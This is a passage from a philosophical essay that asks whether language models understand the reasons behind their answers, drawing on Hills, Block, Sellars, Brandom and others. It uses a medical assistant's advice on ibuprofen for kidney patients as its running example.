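To show what the third condition excludes, Cullity adapts a case in which a driver sees an assassin threatening his uncle. The thought that he has a reason to save his uncle disturbs the driver so much that he starts shaking, loses control and runs the assassin over. He had a reason to stop the assassin, and it caused him to do so, but he would have swerved the same way if the assassin had been standing somewhere else. Someone who responds to a reason is disposed to adjust to the circumstances, as Huck presumably would have done by telling a different lie if the men had asked a different question.

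None of the three conditions requires the agent to say anything. Cullity concludes that being inarticulate does not count against someone when we judge whether they respond to the right reasons. He even finds it admirable in some people who rescued Jews from the Holocaust and could tell interviewers almost nothing about why. Their attention was on the people in danger, and it hadn't occurred to them that helping needed a justification.

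Cullity is less tolerant when a person's actions impose on somebody else. Suppose you block a neighbour's driveway in an emergency, apologise and offer compensation, but never think to explain. Cullity says you have failed to respect the neighbour, but you would not have failed if you had tried to explain and couldn't find the words. He adds that people who can't say what supports a moral judgment have less reason to be confident in it, since irrelevant influences often sway such judgments.

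Huck's decency is fragile for a similar reason. He has no argument against his belief that helping Jim is wrong, so on another day he might act on it. He seems to respond to the value of Jim's freedom, but it is doubtful that he understands it.

### Tacit knowledge in language models

Could a language model likewise have knowledge that it doesn't state? In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed conditions for attributing *tacit knowledge* of a rule to a neural network, such as a language model. His conditions require more than behavior that conforms to the rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats from dogs. Its behavior may conform to both a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slit pupils, so its successes don't show which rule it uses, if either.

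Davies's main condition is *causal systematicity*. Where several answers follow a common pattern of meaning, a common mechanism inside the system must produce them. One medical assistant might have memorised separate refusals for the NSAIDs ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac, while another might have a single mechanism for NSAIDs that produces all three refusals. The two give identical answers unless someone interferes with their workings. Disabling the shared mechanism changes all three answers, while disabling one memorised refusal leaves the other two in place.

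The other conditions support this one. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, or there would be no pattern of meaning for the mechanism to match. Inputs that are alike in meaning must also share some internal feature that sends them to the same mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks fail this last condition, because a network represents "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and the two representations share no identical part. Budding replies that the shared feature needn't be identical. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, which may be enough to send them to the same mechanism.

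Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered a small part of the model to change a single fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The new answer carried over to paraphrases of the question, and answers about other things mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if the model used a common mechanism to answer all the paraphrases. But the edits sometimes failed to carry over or disturbed unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues also later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the experiment may not have found where the model stores the fact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and thinks it reasonable to expect tacit knowledge in newer models too.

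Even if she is right, a model can have tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower stands without understanding why anything is so. A single mechanism for NSAIDs would likewise give the medical assistant tacit knowledge only of the rule. To have tacit knowledge of the reason, it would need a mechanism that represents the threat to the kidneys' blood supply. That mechanism would have to contribute both to refusing ibuprofen to the ordinary patient and to relaxing the ban for a dialysis patient who no longer produces urine. If researchers suppressed it and both answers changed, this would be better evidence of understanding than well-written explanations.

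### When explaining is the easy part

People commonly learn to do something before they can explain it, and some never can explain it. Ryle's chess player, who knows all the maxims but plays badly, is an exception among people but may be closer to the norm among language models. Imitation training rewards a model for reproducing other people's explanations, so it can learn to write a good paragraph on prostaglandins whether or not that explanation plays any part in how it answers patients.

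This changes how strongly an explanation counts as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people who understand a treatment can explain it well, and only 10% of people who don't. A good explanation then raises the odds that a person understands sevenfold, and a failure to explain cuts them to a third. Suppose also that a language model would explain the treatment well 99% of the time if it understood and 90% of the time if it didn't. A good explanation then raises the odds by a factor of only 1.1, while a failure cuts them to a tenth. An examiner should therefore treat a failure to explain as stronger evidence against understanding in a language model than in a nurse. The model's failure would be weaker evidence if models, like Turner, often know things they can't report, because the 99% figure would then be too high.

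An examiner can learn more from a model's explanation by testing whether the model can use it. Ryle imagines someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. He calls this "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession". A medical assistant that has explained how ibuprofen can harm the kidneys should be able to advise on an invented painkiller that reduces their blood supply through a different mechanism. If it recommends the new drug to a patient with kidney disease because no guideline forbids it, it has only museum-possession of its explanation of ibuprofen. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the model's stated reason for any particular answer was the one that produced it, since a model's explanations can be wrong about how it reached an answer.

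## Understanding why as a set of abilities

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills thinks that understanding why something is right or wrong consists of a set of abilities, such as using an explanation to judge a new case, which someone who only recites the explanation can't do. She set out these abilities in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), while discussing what might be wrong with taking somebody else's word on a moral question.

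### Being told and understanding

Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) quotes one of Hills's examples. Mary has thought a lot about eating meat and understands why it is wrong (the example assumes that it is). She tells Eleanor that it is wrong because modern farming is cruel to animals, and Eleanor believes her. Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, and she even knows why. But she can't say what follows for animals that farmers keep in better conditions, or for fish.

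Philosophers call being told something *testimony*. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) accepts that testimony can give people moral knowledge but argues that it usually can't give them understanding. She compares understanding to know-how, which people usually get by practice, and thinks someone like Eleanor needs practice at judging cases.

Hills thinks it is sometimes acceptable to take moral questions on trust. She discusses Peter, a character invented by the philosopher Karen Jones, who sincerely opposes sexism but recognises only the most blatant examples. When women he knows call a man sexist for some subtler reason, he often can't see what they mean, even after they explain. Jones thinks he should take their word for it, and he will probably behave better if he does, but he still won't be able to recognise the next case himself.

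A guideline to avoid NSAIDs in kidney disease, given without a reason, is the medical equivalent of what Hills calls *pure* testimony. An assistant that has learned the guideline may be in Peter's position.

### The six abilities

Let $p$ be a moral claim and $q$ the reason why it is true. On Hills's account, people who understand why $p$ judge that $p$, and that $q$ is the reason. In the right sort of circumstances, they can also:

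1. follow someone else's explanation of why $p$;
2. explain why $p$ in their own words;
3. conclude that $p$, or that $p$ is probably true, from the information that $q$;
4. conclude that $p'$, or that $p'$ is probably true, from the information that $q'$, where $p'$ and $q'$ resemble $p$ and $q$ but are not identical to them;
5. give the right explanation, $q$, when they have the information that $p$;
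6. give the right explanation, $q'$, when they have the information that $p'$.

It must also be true that $p$, and that $q$ is why $p$. Hills thinks each ability is necessary and suspects the six together are enough, though she allows that there may be others. According to *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw 2024), most recent work shares her assumption that moral understanding is a kind of understanding why.

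Advice about ibuprofen is largely medical, but it has the same structure once the reason includes the value the advice serves. Here $p$ is that the patient with chronic kidney disease and a sore back should not take ibuprofen, and $q$ is that the drug could reduce kidney function the patient needs to live well for years. For the dying patient, $p'$ is that ibuprofen may be worth its risks, and $q'$ is that someone in bad pain with days to live needs comfort more than kidney protection.

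How much could an assistant do if it had only memorised the rule "no ibuprofen for people with kidney disease" and a sentence about blood flow to explain it?

An AI system could appear to follow an explanation just by agreeing with it, so a better check is to give it a bad explanation. If a doctor said that ibuprofen harms the kidneys because it irritates the stomach, someone following the explanation would notice that the reason doesn't support the conclusion.

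Explaining in one's own words is also easy to fake. Fresh wording suggests that a person isn't reciting, but a language model can reword a memorised paragraph repeatedly. A model can show the fifth ability, giving the reason for the usual advice, just by repeating a memorised sentence.

The third ability is easy to fake if the examiner mentions kidney disease, because the rule links kidney disease to the answer. It is harder to fake if the examiner says only that the patient's kidneys are barely working and that a certain drug would reduce their blood supply.

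The memorised rule fails for the fourth and sixth abilities. Applied to the facts about the dying patient, it leads to the wrong conclusion. If the examiner says that ibuprofen may be worth its risks for this patient and asks why, the memorised sentence about blood flow supports the opposite advice.

The case of the dialysis patient who no longer produces urine makes the sixth ability more demanding. Short-term ibuprofen may be acceptable for both patients, but for different reasons. The dialysis patient has little or no kidney function left to lose, while the other patient may have plenty, but protecting it no longer matters much. A system that swapped these explanations would give both patients the right advice without understanding why it was right.

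Hills doesn't specify how similar the new case has to be, and a careless examiner could make it too similar. If $p'$ is that the patient should not take naproxen, a memorised list of NSAIDs is enough to answer correctly. The dying patient is a better choice because a small change to the question changes the answer. But a system could have memorised that published exception too, and it could fake any of the six abilities for a case it had already seen.

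### Applying the criterion to machines

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review, compare the ways in which philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists talk about understanding. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One, called LOOK-UP, contains a table of measured distances. The other, called EQUATION, calculates the distance from

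$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ is the time. On a test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance and the measurements don't.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who are asked which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks getting the answers right is at least part of understanding, so she could choose LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks the score is only indirect evidence of understanding. He could choose EQUATION because it contains the relationship between time and distance.

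The review describes two kinds of account without favoring either. On *model-based* accounts, understanding depends on what is inside the system, while on *ability-based* accounts it depends on what the system can do. Either kind can add further requirements, such as subjective experience or the right history of contact with the thing understood.

Hills defines understanding why as a set of abilities, but that doesn't commit her to Dr Benchmark's choice. If LOOK-UP's table has entries only for whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. A test of new cases can therefore favour EQUATION without anyone looking inside it. Hills's fourth ability likewise requires someone to apply moral reasons to new cases.

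Passing the test does not establish how much the system understands. EQUATION would be badly wrong about a feather, so it would be rash to say it understands falling objects in general. Likewise, an assistant that handles new questions about painkillers may understand pain relief in kidney disease but very little about antibiotics. Chen and colleagues also recommend specifying which system the claim is about. A hospital assistant that can search the guidelines might find the exception for the dying patient there, so an examiner has to decide whether to test the model alone or with access to the guidelines.

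Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, apply an ability-based standard to algorithms, step-by-step procedures such as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The first three levels of understanding require someone to use the method (for 24 and 15, the answer is 3), show the steps and write it as computer code. They point out that a hard-coded script could do all of this. Higher levels require explanations suited to a particular audience and reasoning about what happens when something changes. One question is whether doubling the larger number always increases the number of divisions needed. It doesn't, since 3 and 2 take two divisions, while 6 and 2 take one.

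That is a much better question, because nobody can answer it just by carrying out the method. But a programmer who had already seen the question could put the answer in a script, so even a harder question has to be new.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) applies Hills's list to machines. She argues that none of the six abilities requires consciousness, since they are abilities to reason and to apply moral concepts in new situations. But she doesn't think acting well is enough to show understanding, because someone might follow a moral rulebook, recognising reasons and giving each its proper weight, without understanding any of it.

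Semler seems to be right about the six abilities. Her opponents can reply that the list is incomplete, and that nobody who has never felt anything could understand why pain matters. Hills allows that there may be further abilities, which leaves room for this reply. Semler admits that her position is partly speculative, because she thinks nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness.

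### A machine with every answer stored

If understanding is a set of abilities, a system that copied them perfectly would seem to understand. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues against the parallel claim about intelligence. He thinks two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

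Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever the examiner types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and produces the next line. A medical version would store every sensible consultation. It would correctly advise the ordinary patient, the dying patient and any other patient, and would reword its explanations as often as the examiner wanted. It would seem to have all six abilities, but it would only be looking up lines.

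Nobody could build Block's look-up table machine. A conversation of a hundred words, with ten sensible choices for each word, could go in $10^{100}$ ways, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. If a real system does well on a wide range of new cases, it must be doing something besides retrieving whole answers. This is a good reply to the worry that actual models are giant look-up tables, but it doesn't answer Block, whose argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

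In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. If he is right, an examiner could in principle tell from the machine's replies that it isn't intelligent. It is hard to see how, though, if the store really contains a sensible reply to everything the examiner might say.

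A better defence of Hills is to take her wording literally. She requires people to *draw* a conclusion *from* the information that $q$. Block's machine only matches one string of letters to another, without drawing any conclusion. On this reading, it lacks the third and fourth abilities, even though its answers look exactly like those of someone who has them.

Under this defence, even many right answers are only evidence of the abilities, and what happens inside the system also matters. Hills's account becomes what Chen and colleagues call a hybrid, which combines abilities with internal properties. That seems a reasonable concession, because internal properties aren't enough by themselves either. As Chen and colleagues point out, we might hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if the person often misapplied it, even if researchers found the law encoded in the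 person's brain.

An actual medical assistant might have memorised the advice for dying patients but work out the advice for others, and a single right answer wouldn't show which it had done.

### The fabric of moral life

Other philosophers think Hills asks for too little. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor hold that moral agents have a holistic, integrated and richly embodied understanding of "the fabric of moral life". A system could presumably explain a few hundred verdicts about painkillers and still fall far short of that understanding.

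Semler replies that many humans are a long way from it too. People often rely on intuitions, find their moral judgments confusing, and hold conflicting views. Even philosophers struggle to make their ethical views fully coherent. If understanding required a complete and coherent grasp of moral life, hardly anyone would have it.

Her reply works better against "holistic" than against "embodied". A person whose ethical views are incoherent still has a body and has felt pain. Wallach and Vallor could therefore lower their standard of coherence until ordinary people met it, and still exclude a language model for lacking a body. They would then have to explain why having a body matters, which the six abilities don't settle.

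Semler does keep one part of their demand, that moral understanding involves connections between different reasons and actions. Suppose the dying patient's daughter arrives on Thursday, and the patient wants to be awake to talk to her. Stronger painkillers often make people drowsy, so her visit is a reason to consider ibuprofen that has nothing to do with kidneys or, strictly, with pain. An assistant that equated comfort with a low pain score would miss it. An examiner can test for such connections by choosing the new cases for Hills's fourth ability from a wider range of situations in life.

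### Is understanding just more knowledge?

Sliwa agrees that Mary understands something Eleanor doesn't, but she thinks Mary simply knows more. Mary knows how farmers keep and slaughter animals and in what ways this is cruel, while Eleanor knows only that it is cruel somehow. On Sliwa's view, to understand why $p$ is to know enough about why $p$. How much is enough depends on context, just as whether a drawer counts as empty depends on context. If Sliwa is right, understanding is not a separate mental state, and Hills's abilities are effects of knowledge.

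Stephen Grimm, who co-wrote the machine-understanding review, had already raised a problem for views like this. A student might accept every step of a mathematical proof, and every further explanation of the steps, on a teacher's word without ever seeing why the theorem is true. No amount of extra knowledge seems to produce understanding.

Sliwa replies that accepting what experts say is not the same as learning what they know. In her example, a doctor tells Smith, who is also a doctor, and Jones, who isn't, that their friend died of small cell carcinoma, a lung cancer. Both believe it, and both can now rule out a car crash and a heart attack. Smith can also rule out large cell lung cancer, a possibility Jones couldn't have considered. Sliwa measures how much people know by the possibilities they can recognise and rule out, not by how many true sentences they accept.

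This makes Sliwa's view harder for language models to satisfy than it first appears. An assistant may produce many true sentences about ibuprofen and blood flow, but if it can't tell that a new drug with the same effect is unsafe for the kidney patient, it knows rather little by her measure. Asking about such a drug also tests Hills's fourth ability.

The two philosophers disagree more sharply about explanation. Sliwa describes Julie, who always does the right thing because she notices what matters in a situation. When someone asks why, Julie can only say "it's just the right thing to do", yet Sliwa credits her with deep moral understanding. Sliwa also discusses George Orwell, who watched a condemned man in Burma step around a puddle on the way to the gallows. Orwell wrote that he then saw how wrong it was to cut a life short, a conclusion he hadn't reached by reasoning.

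Sliwa holds that the general capacity for moral understanding is an ability to acquire moral knowledge, whether through reasoning, perception, emotion or experience. She therefore rejects Hills's claim that understanding requires the ability to explain. She is probably right that Julie can understand without being able to explain, but there is less reason to excuse a language model from explaining, since language models can do it easily.

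Hills and Sliwa also disagree about luck. Hills imagines a school whose history textbooks are all wildly inaccurate except for one copy. The pupil who happens to get that copy reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills says the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't *know* why, because luck played too large a part for knowledge. Sliwa denies that the pupil understands why. She points out that it sounds strange to say that Jane understands why she ought to give to charity but doesn't know why.

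A model that learned medicine from the web is a little like this pupil, since the web contains bad medical advice as well as good. If Hills is right, it doesn't matter whether the model was lucky in what it learned, as long as it can reason correctly from it. If Sliwa is right, this kind of luck rules out understanding, so we would also want to know whether the model can tell good sources from bad.

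### What a test needs

Even if Sliwa is right that understanding is a kind of knowledge, Hills's list is a useful guide to testing for it. An examiner could start with one patient and change one fact at a time:

| The patient with chronic kidney disease | Ibuprofen? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| has a sore back | Avoid | The patient will need their kidneys for years |
| has a sore knee instead | Avoid | The same reason |
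| has days to live and is in bad pain | May be worth the risk | Comfort now matters more than the future of the kidneys |
| is on dialysis and produces no urine | May be safe for a short time | There is little or no kidney function left to lose |
| will have an operation on Friday to remove both kidneys | Avoid | The drug could cause bleeding during the operation |

An assistant that always refuses ibuprofen gives the right advice in three of the five cases. If it always adds that avoiding the drug will protect the kidneys, it gives the right advice for the right reason in only two, because the patient who is about to lose both kidneys should avoid it for a different reason. The sore knee is included to catch the opposite fault, since a system that had learned to look for exceptions might change its answer whenever a detail changed, even an irrelevant one.

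The examiner should also check each explanation against the assistant's other answers. If the assistant tells the dying patient that a few days of ibuprofen won't hurt the kidneys, the examiner can ask whether an ordinary kidney patient could take it for a few days. If the assistant says no, the reason it gave the dying patient doesn't fit its other advice.

Examiners can't reuse the same patients indefinitely. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. If developers train a model on the five cases in the table, its answers to them will reveal little about what it understands.

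## Giving reasons and answering for them

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that to call someone's state of mind knowledge is to place it in the "logical space of reasons", the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says". His successors applied the idea to understanding. On their view, a doctor understands her advice because she takes part in a practice where people ask each other for reasons and hold each other to the answers. Like Hills, they ask what a person can do with a reason, but they also ask whether the person has to stand by it.

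### Patterns and rules

Sellars's *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) distinguishes between merely conforming to a rule and obeying it. A faulty program that refuses to recommend any drug conforms to a guideline against recommending ibuprofen to kidney patients, but the guideline has nothing to do with why it refuses. A pharmacist who knows the guideline and refuses because of it is obeying it.

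He then raises a difficulty about learning to speak. If speaking a language meant obeying its rules, a child would have to understand the rules before she could say anything. But people state rules in words, so she would already need a language to learn her first one. Yet a child who says "red" in front of red things isn't like the faulty program either, because it is no accident that her words fit the rule.

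Sellars's solution is a middle case he calls pattern-governed behaviour. His example is the dance a bee uses to tell the hive where it has found food. The bee has no plan of the dance in mind, but each turn and wiggle happens because of its place in the dance, since bees that danced in this pattern helped their hives survive.

Parents shape their children's behaviour as natural selection shaped that of the bees. In later essays, Sellars distinguishes rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but only the clockmaker can act on that rule. Similarly, children ought to call red things red, and their parents act on this rule by correcting a child who calls a tomato green. The child then answers correctly because of a rule that only her parents follow. She starts to follow it herself once she can recognise wrong answers, including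 her own.

Language models fit the middle case rather well, at least after reward training. People who mark a correct answer as better than an incorrect one do roughly what the parents do. Nobody corrects a model like this while it learns to predict web text, although most of that text came from people whose parents had corrected them. So a model's good advice is no accident, even if the model has never obeyed a rule. It is harder to say whether a model ever gets beyond this stage, as children do.

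### The parrot and the score

Robert Brandom, who built on Sellars's work in *Making It Explicit* (1994), imagines a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may pick out red things as reliably as any person, but it doesn't have the concept *red*. It doesn't take "that's red" to follow from "that's scarlet", to imply "that's coloured" or to rule out "that's green".

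Brandom's view is called inferentialism because it says that grasping a concept means mastering inferences like these. The inferences depend on what else one accepts. As Muhammad explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (2026), "it's red" is a reason to think a raspberry is ripe but a reason to think a blackberry isn't. Likewise, "it could damage the kidneys" counts heavily against a drug for most patients but hardly at all for someone with days to live.

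Brandom compares conversation to a game in which everyone keeps score of what everyone else has said. The score has three main elements:

- **Commitment.** Someone who asserts a claim vouches for it, lets others use it as a premise and takes on the job of defending it. They are also committed to what follows from it, whether or not they notice. A doctor who tells a patient to avoid all NSAIDs has ruled out naproxen, even if she has forgotten that naproxen is one.
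- **Entitlement.** This is the right to hold a commitment. Speakers often have it by default until someone raises a serious doubt. They can then defend it by giving a reason, or by pointing to somebody else who has one.
- **Incompatibility.** Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. People often commit themselves to incompatible claims, but they can't be entitled to both.

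A speaker can be entitled to make a claim without understanding why it is true. A nurse who defends her advice by saying that Kidney Care UK recommends it is entitled to give it, even though she may not know the charity's reasons. If she says that one tablet will destroy the patient's kidneys, she claims more than she is entitled to. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies this point to language models. Readers may use a model's overstated claim as a premise, and nobody ever holds the model accountable for it.

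### Keeping score on the assistant

Suppose a woman asks the medical assistant about her mother, who has chronic kidney disease and a sore back. The assistant makes a mistake at the end of the conversation.

| What happens | What the assistant is committed to | What it loses entitlement to | What it must withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter asks about ibuprofen. The assistant advises against it, because it could damage kidneys that her mother will need for years. | Ibuprofen can damage the kidneys; the mother will need hers for years; she should avoid ibuprofen and, by the same reasoning, naproxen | Nothing | Nothing |
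| The daughter objects that her uncle has the same disease and takes ibuprofen without trouble. The assistant replies that a risky drug doesn't harm everyone. | The same claims, and that the uncle's experience doesn't show the drug is safe | Nothing, since his good luck is compatible with a risk | Nothing |
| The daughter explains that her mother has days to live and is in bad pain. The assistant accepts this. | The mother has days to live | That she will need her kidneys for years, and so the advice that rested on it | That claim and the flat advice against ibuprofen, but not the claim that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys |
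| The daughter asks about naproxen instead. The assistant says no, because her mother will need her kidneys. | The mother has days to live, and she needs her kidneys protected for the future | The reason it has just given | Its refusal of naproxen, unless it has another reason, such as the risk of bleeding |

When the assistant learns that the mother is dying, its claim about what ibuprofen does to kidneys remains true. Its claim about why her kidneys matter no longer holds, and that is the claim about the value served. An assistant could apologize gracefully to the daughter and still give the wrong answer about naproxen, in which case it would not have withdrawn that claim.

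The daughter might not notice the mistake, but a doctor reading over her shoulder would. On Brandom's account, each keeps their own score, and neither needs to look inside the assistant to do it.

### The case against language models

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends an article's claim that language models don't understand language because they take no part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. The argument relies on Brandom's criticism of *regularism*, the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. An assistant that refused to recommend ibuprofen on weekdays but recommended it on Sundays would be behaving regularly. To say that it goes wrong on Sundays, we need a rule that it ought to follow, and we can't get that rule from a description of its habits.

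Sambrotta argues that children learn from people who treat them as answerable. A parent who corrects a child assumes she has committed herself to something and expects her to put it right. Developers who train a model, he says, only adjust which words it is likely to produce. He accepts that fine-tuning on human feedback introduces some correction, but thinks the model still learns only statistical norms about which words go together. He concludes that its answers simulate assertions, and that users treat them as real ones in a kind of make-believe. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes a similar view: models generate possible moves in the game of giving reasons, and people decide what standing those moves have.

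Sambrotta is right about regularism, but he is too quick to infer what a model has learned from how it learns. A child's learning also involves changes in the strength of connections between brain cells, and nobody infers that she has learned only norms about brain cells. Williams and Bayne (2024) suggest that models are a little like children at an early stage of learning to speak. Sambrotta rejects this because he thinks models aren't even partly sensitive to what follows from what. He supports this claim about what models can do by describing their training, and cites no experiment on their answers.

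### One answer from Claude

In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and examined its answer. Claude replied that adults should be free to choose their relationships, and that AI companions can bring lonely people "genuine comfort" but carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that governments should regulate AI companions rather than ban them.

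Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider, using harsher terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed that the concerns were serious and called for stronger regulation, but it still opposed a ban, pointing out that we regulate social media and dating apps. Muhammad objects that if companies are manipulating lonely people, those people's choices may not be free in the way Claude's first answer assumed. Claude never revised that assumption or explained why such exploitation calls only for regulation.

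Muhammad then asked Claude to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude said this would contradict the benefits it had described and make a ban easier to defend, but it never said its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude was better at describing how a reasonable speaker would change its mind than at changing its own.

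Claude arguably had good reason to hold back. The studies were hypothetical, and a pharmacist who is asked to suppose that a drug is dangerous shouldn't warn her customers about it. The claims may also have been compatible, since a product can comfort some lonely people and still leave its users worse off on average. A better test would give the model a correction that it has good reason to accept, then ask about something else that depends on the old claim, as the daughter does when she asks about naproxen.

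Muhammad considers the objection that many people would have hedged just as much, and replies that when people lose track of their commitments, others can hold them to what they said and make them put it right. Muhammad argues that Claude isn't bound by its earlier answers, and that readers mostly supply any continuity between them. But if that is the decisive difference, no transcript could have shown it, and Claude would have failed even if it had withdrawn its claim outright.

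### Concepts from text alone

Other philosophers start from inferentialism and reach the opposite conclusion. Brandom distinguishes *sentience*, the conscious awareness that animals have, from *sapience*, the capacity for conceptual understanding. Ryan Simonelli argues that sapience is possible without sentience, contrary to what many people assume. He made the case in a 2025 talk at the Zurich conference *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism* and in a 2026 paper, both titled *Sapience without Sentience*. He starts from a strong form of inferentialism, on which inferences fix the meaning of every expression. He argues that a model can learn to draw those inferences from text alone, so language models have concepts although they feel nothing.

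The parrot can pick out a red tomato but can't infer that scarlet things are red. A model trained only on text has never seen a tomato, but it can draw that inference and can also infer that red things aren't green. If the parrot lacks the concept of red because it can't draw such inferences, an inferentialist needs some further reason to deny the concept to the model.

Bahareh Izadi offered such a reason at the same conference. She argued that a participant must recognise others' authority to hold it to account, be able to undertake commitments and have standing in the community. In her view, language models meet none of these conditions. Marchettoni (2025) requires less in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, arguing that a system can belong in that space if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, however complicated its workings are.

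Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, find the theory a good fit for a different reason. Some theories trace the meaning of words to what speakers intend, so we would have to settle whether a language model has intentions before applying them to it. Inferentialism starts from how sentences are used in reasoning, which lets us interpret a model's output while staying neutral about its mind. This is an advantage, but it supports much less than Simonelli's conclusion. The sentences in a medical textbook also follow from and rule out one another, but the textbook has no concepts.

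Arai and Tsugawa also develop a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on training with human ratings. Such a theory would be risky in medicine, because people can agree on a bad judgment, as Plato's audience of children would have done in choosing the cook over the doctor.

The blog post *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* summarises an intermediate position from the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, who compares a model's output to a rumour. A rumour means something, and people can question it and trace its origin, even though no single person vouches for it. The comparison fits the medical assistant less well, because the daughter can ask the assistant follow-up questions and get answers, which she can't do with a rumour.

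### Must a participant be answerable?

The sceptics' main premise is that only someone answerable for what they say can give reasons. In *If God Looked Into AIs* (2023), Sambrotta discusses why the journal *Nature* and two organisations that advise academic journals opposed listing ChatGPT as an author. They accepted that it might contribute to science but said it couldn't take responsibility for its work. Sambrotta thinks these positions are inconsistent, because taking responsibility for what one says is part of understanding it. We hold people responsible by praising and blaming them, and he argues that machines can't appreciate praise or blame.

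But on Sambrotta's own account, praise and blame serve to influence how people behave, and developers can change how a model behaves without making it suffer. Brandom also allows for sanctions that consist only in a loss of status, as when villagers stop believing a boy who has cried wolf too often. A hospital could likewise stop believing its assistant. The assistant might not mind, but it would take a further argument to show that a speaker must mind losing people's trust to understand what it said.

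A model may lack standing, which other people have to grant, but understanding shouldn't depend on whether they grant it. Dieleman (2025), in *Norms and novelty in the space of reasons*, argues that Brandom's theory can't explain how women came to be excluded from the space of reasons or how they might gain access to it. A woman who had mastered medicine in 1800 understood it, even though almost no university would admit her and few physicians would take her word. The physicians were wrong not to recognise her understanding. If people can deserve standing before they get it, sceptics need to explain what a language model would have to do to deserve it. Much of the answer seems to be keeping track of what it has said and giving up what it can no longer defend.

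Language models do have trouble here that people don't. A model starts each conversation with no record of the others unless its developers have added some form of memory, so if the daughter comes back on Friday, the assistant may repeat advice it withdrew on Monday. Forgetting doesn't by itself cancel a commitment, since someone who forgets a promise is still bound by it, and the daughter could paste Monday's conversation into the new one. A greater worry is that the assistant may be talking to a thousand other families at the same time. A doctor who finds out on Monday that she has been giving patients a bad reason can stop giving it to all of them. When the assistant withdraws a claim in one conversation, the others usually continue as before until the developers retrain the model or revise its instructions.

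An assistant that holds commitments only within a single conversation may still be able to give reasons in that conversation. A man who advises his son an hour before dying has made a real assertion, although nobody can hold him to it the next day. If the assistant accepts that the mother is dying and stops appealing to the future of her kidneys, it has answered the daughter's challenge in the way that matters to her. But the hospital also needs to know whether the assistant would respond the same way to the same fact with the next family, and one good conversation is weak evidence of that.

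Someone also has to answer for the harm if the advice is bad. Sambrotta's commentary rejects the idea that chatbots assert things on somebody else's behalf, because in typical conversations it isn't clear who that would be. But it is often clear enough when a company puts a chatbot on its own website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia nevertheless ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

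In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) warns about this kind of evasion. He thinks models are sensitive to norms but bear no responsibility for meeting them, and that confusing sensitivity with responsibility could let developers and the institutions that use their models avoid answering for the harm they cause. That is a good reason to hold companies liable, but a company can be liable whether or not its model understands the advice it gives. A hospital is responsible both for its leaflets, which understand nothing, and for the mistakes of its junior doctors, who can usually explain why they prescribed what they did.

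## Systems trained by imitation

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, before they know what makes those things just. *Aristotle on Learning to be Good* (Burnyeat, 1980) explains how this could work. Suppose a father tells his daughter that it is fair to split her cake with her brother, and she splits it. She needs both to be told such things and to do them. *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue* (Curzer, 2002) quotes Burnyeat's claim that by doing what others tell you is just, "you will discover that what you have been told is true". On Burnyeat's reading, the girl hasn't really learned that sharing is worthwhile in itself until she values it for that reason and enjoys doing it.

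Commentators say that she now has "the that", meaning she can see that sharing is fair but may have no idea why. "The because" comes later, from teaching. Burnyeat reads Aristotle's lectures on ethics as a course for people who already enjoy acting well and want to understand better what they should do and why. Curzer gives punishment and shame a larger role, but he agrees that the explanations come from teaching rather than habit.

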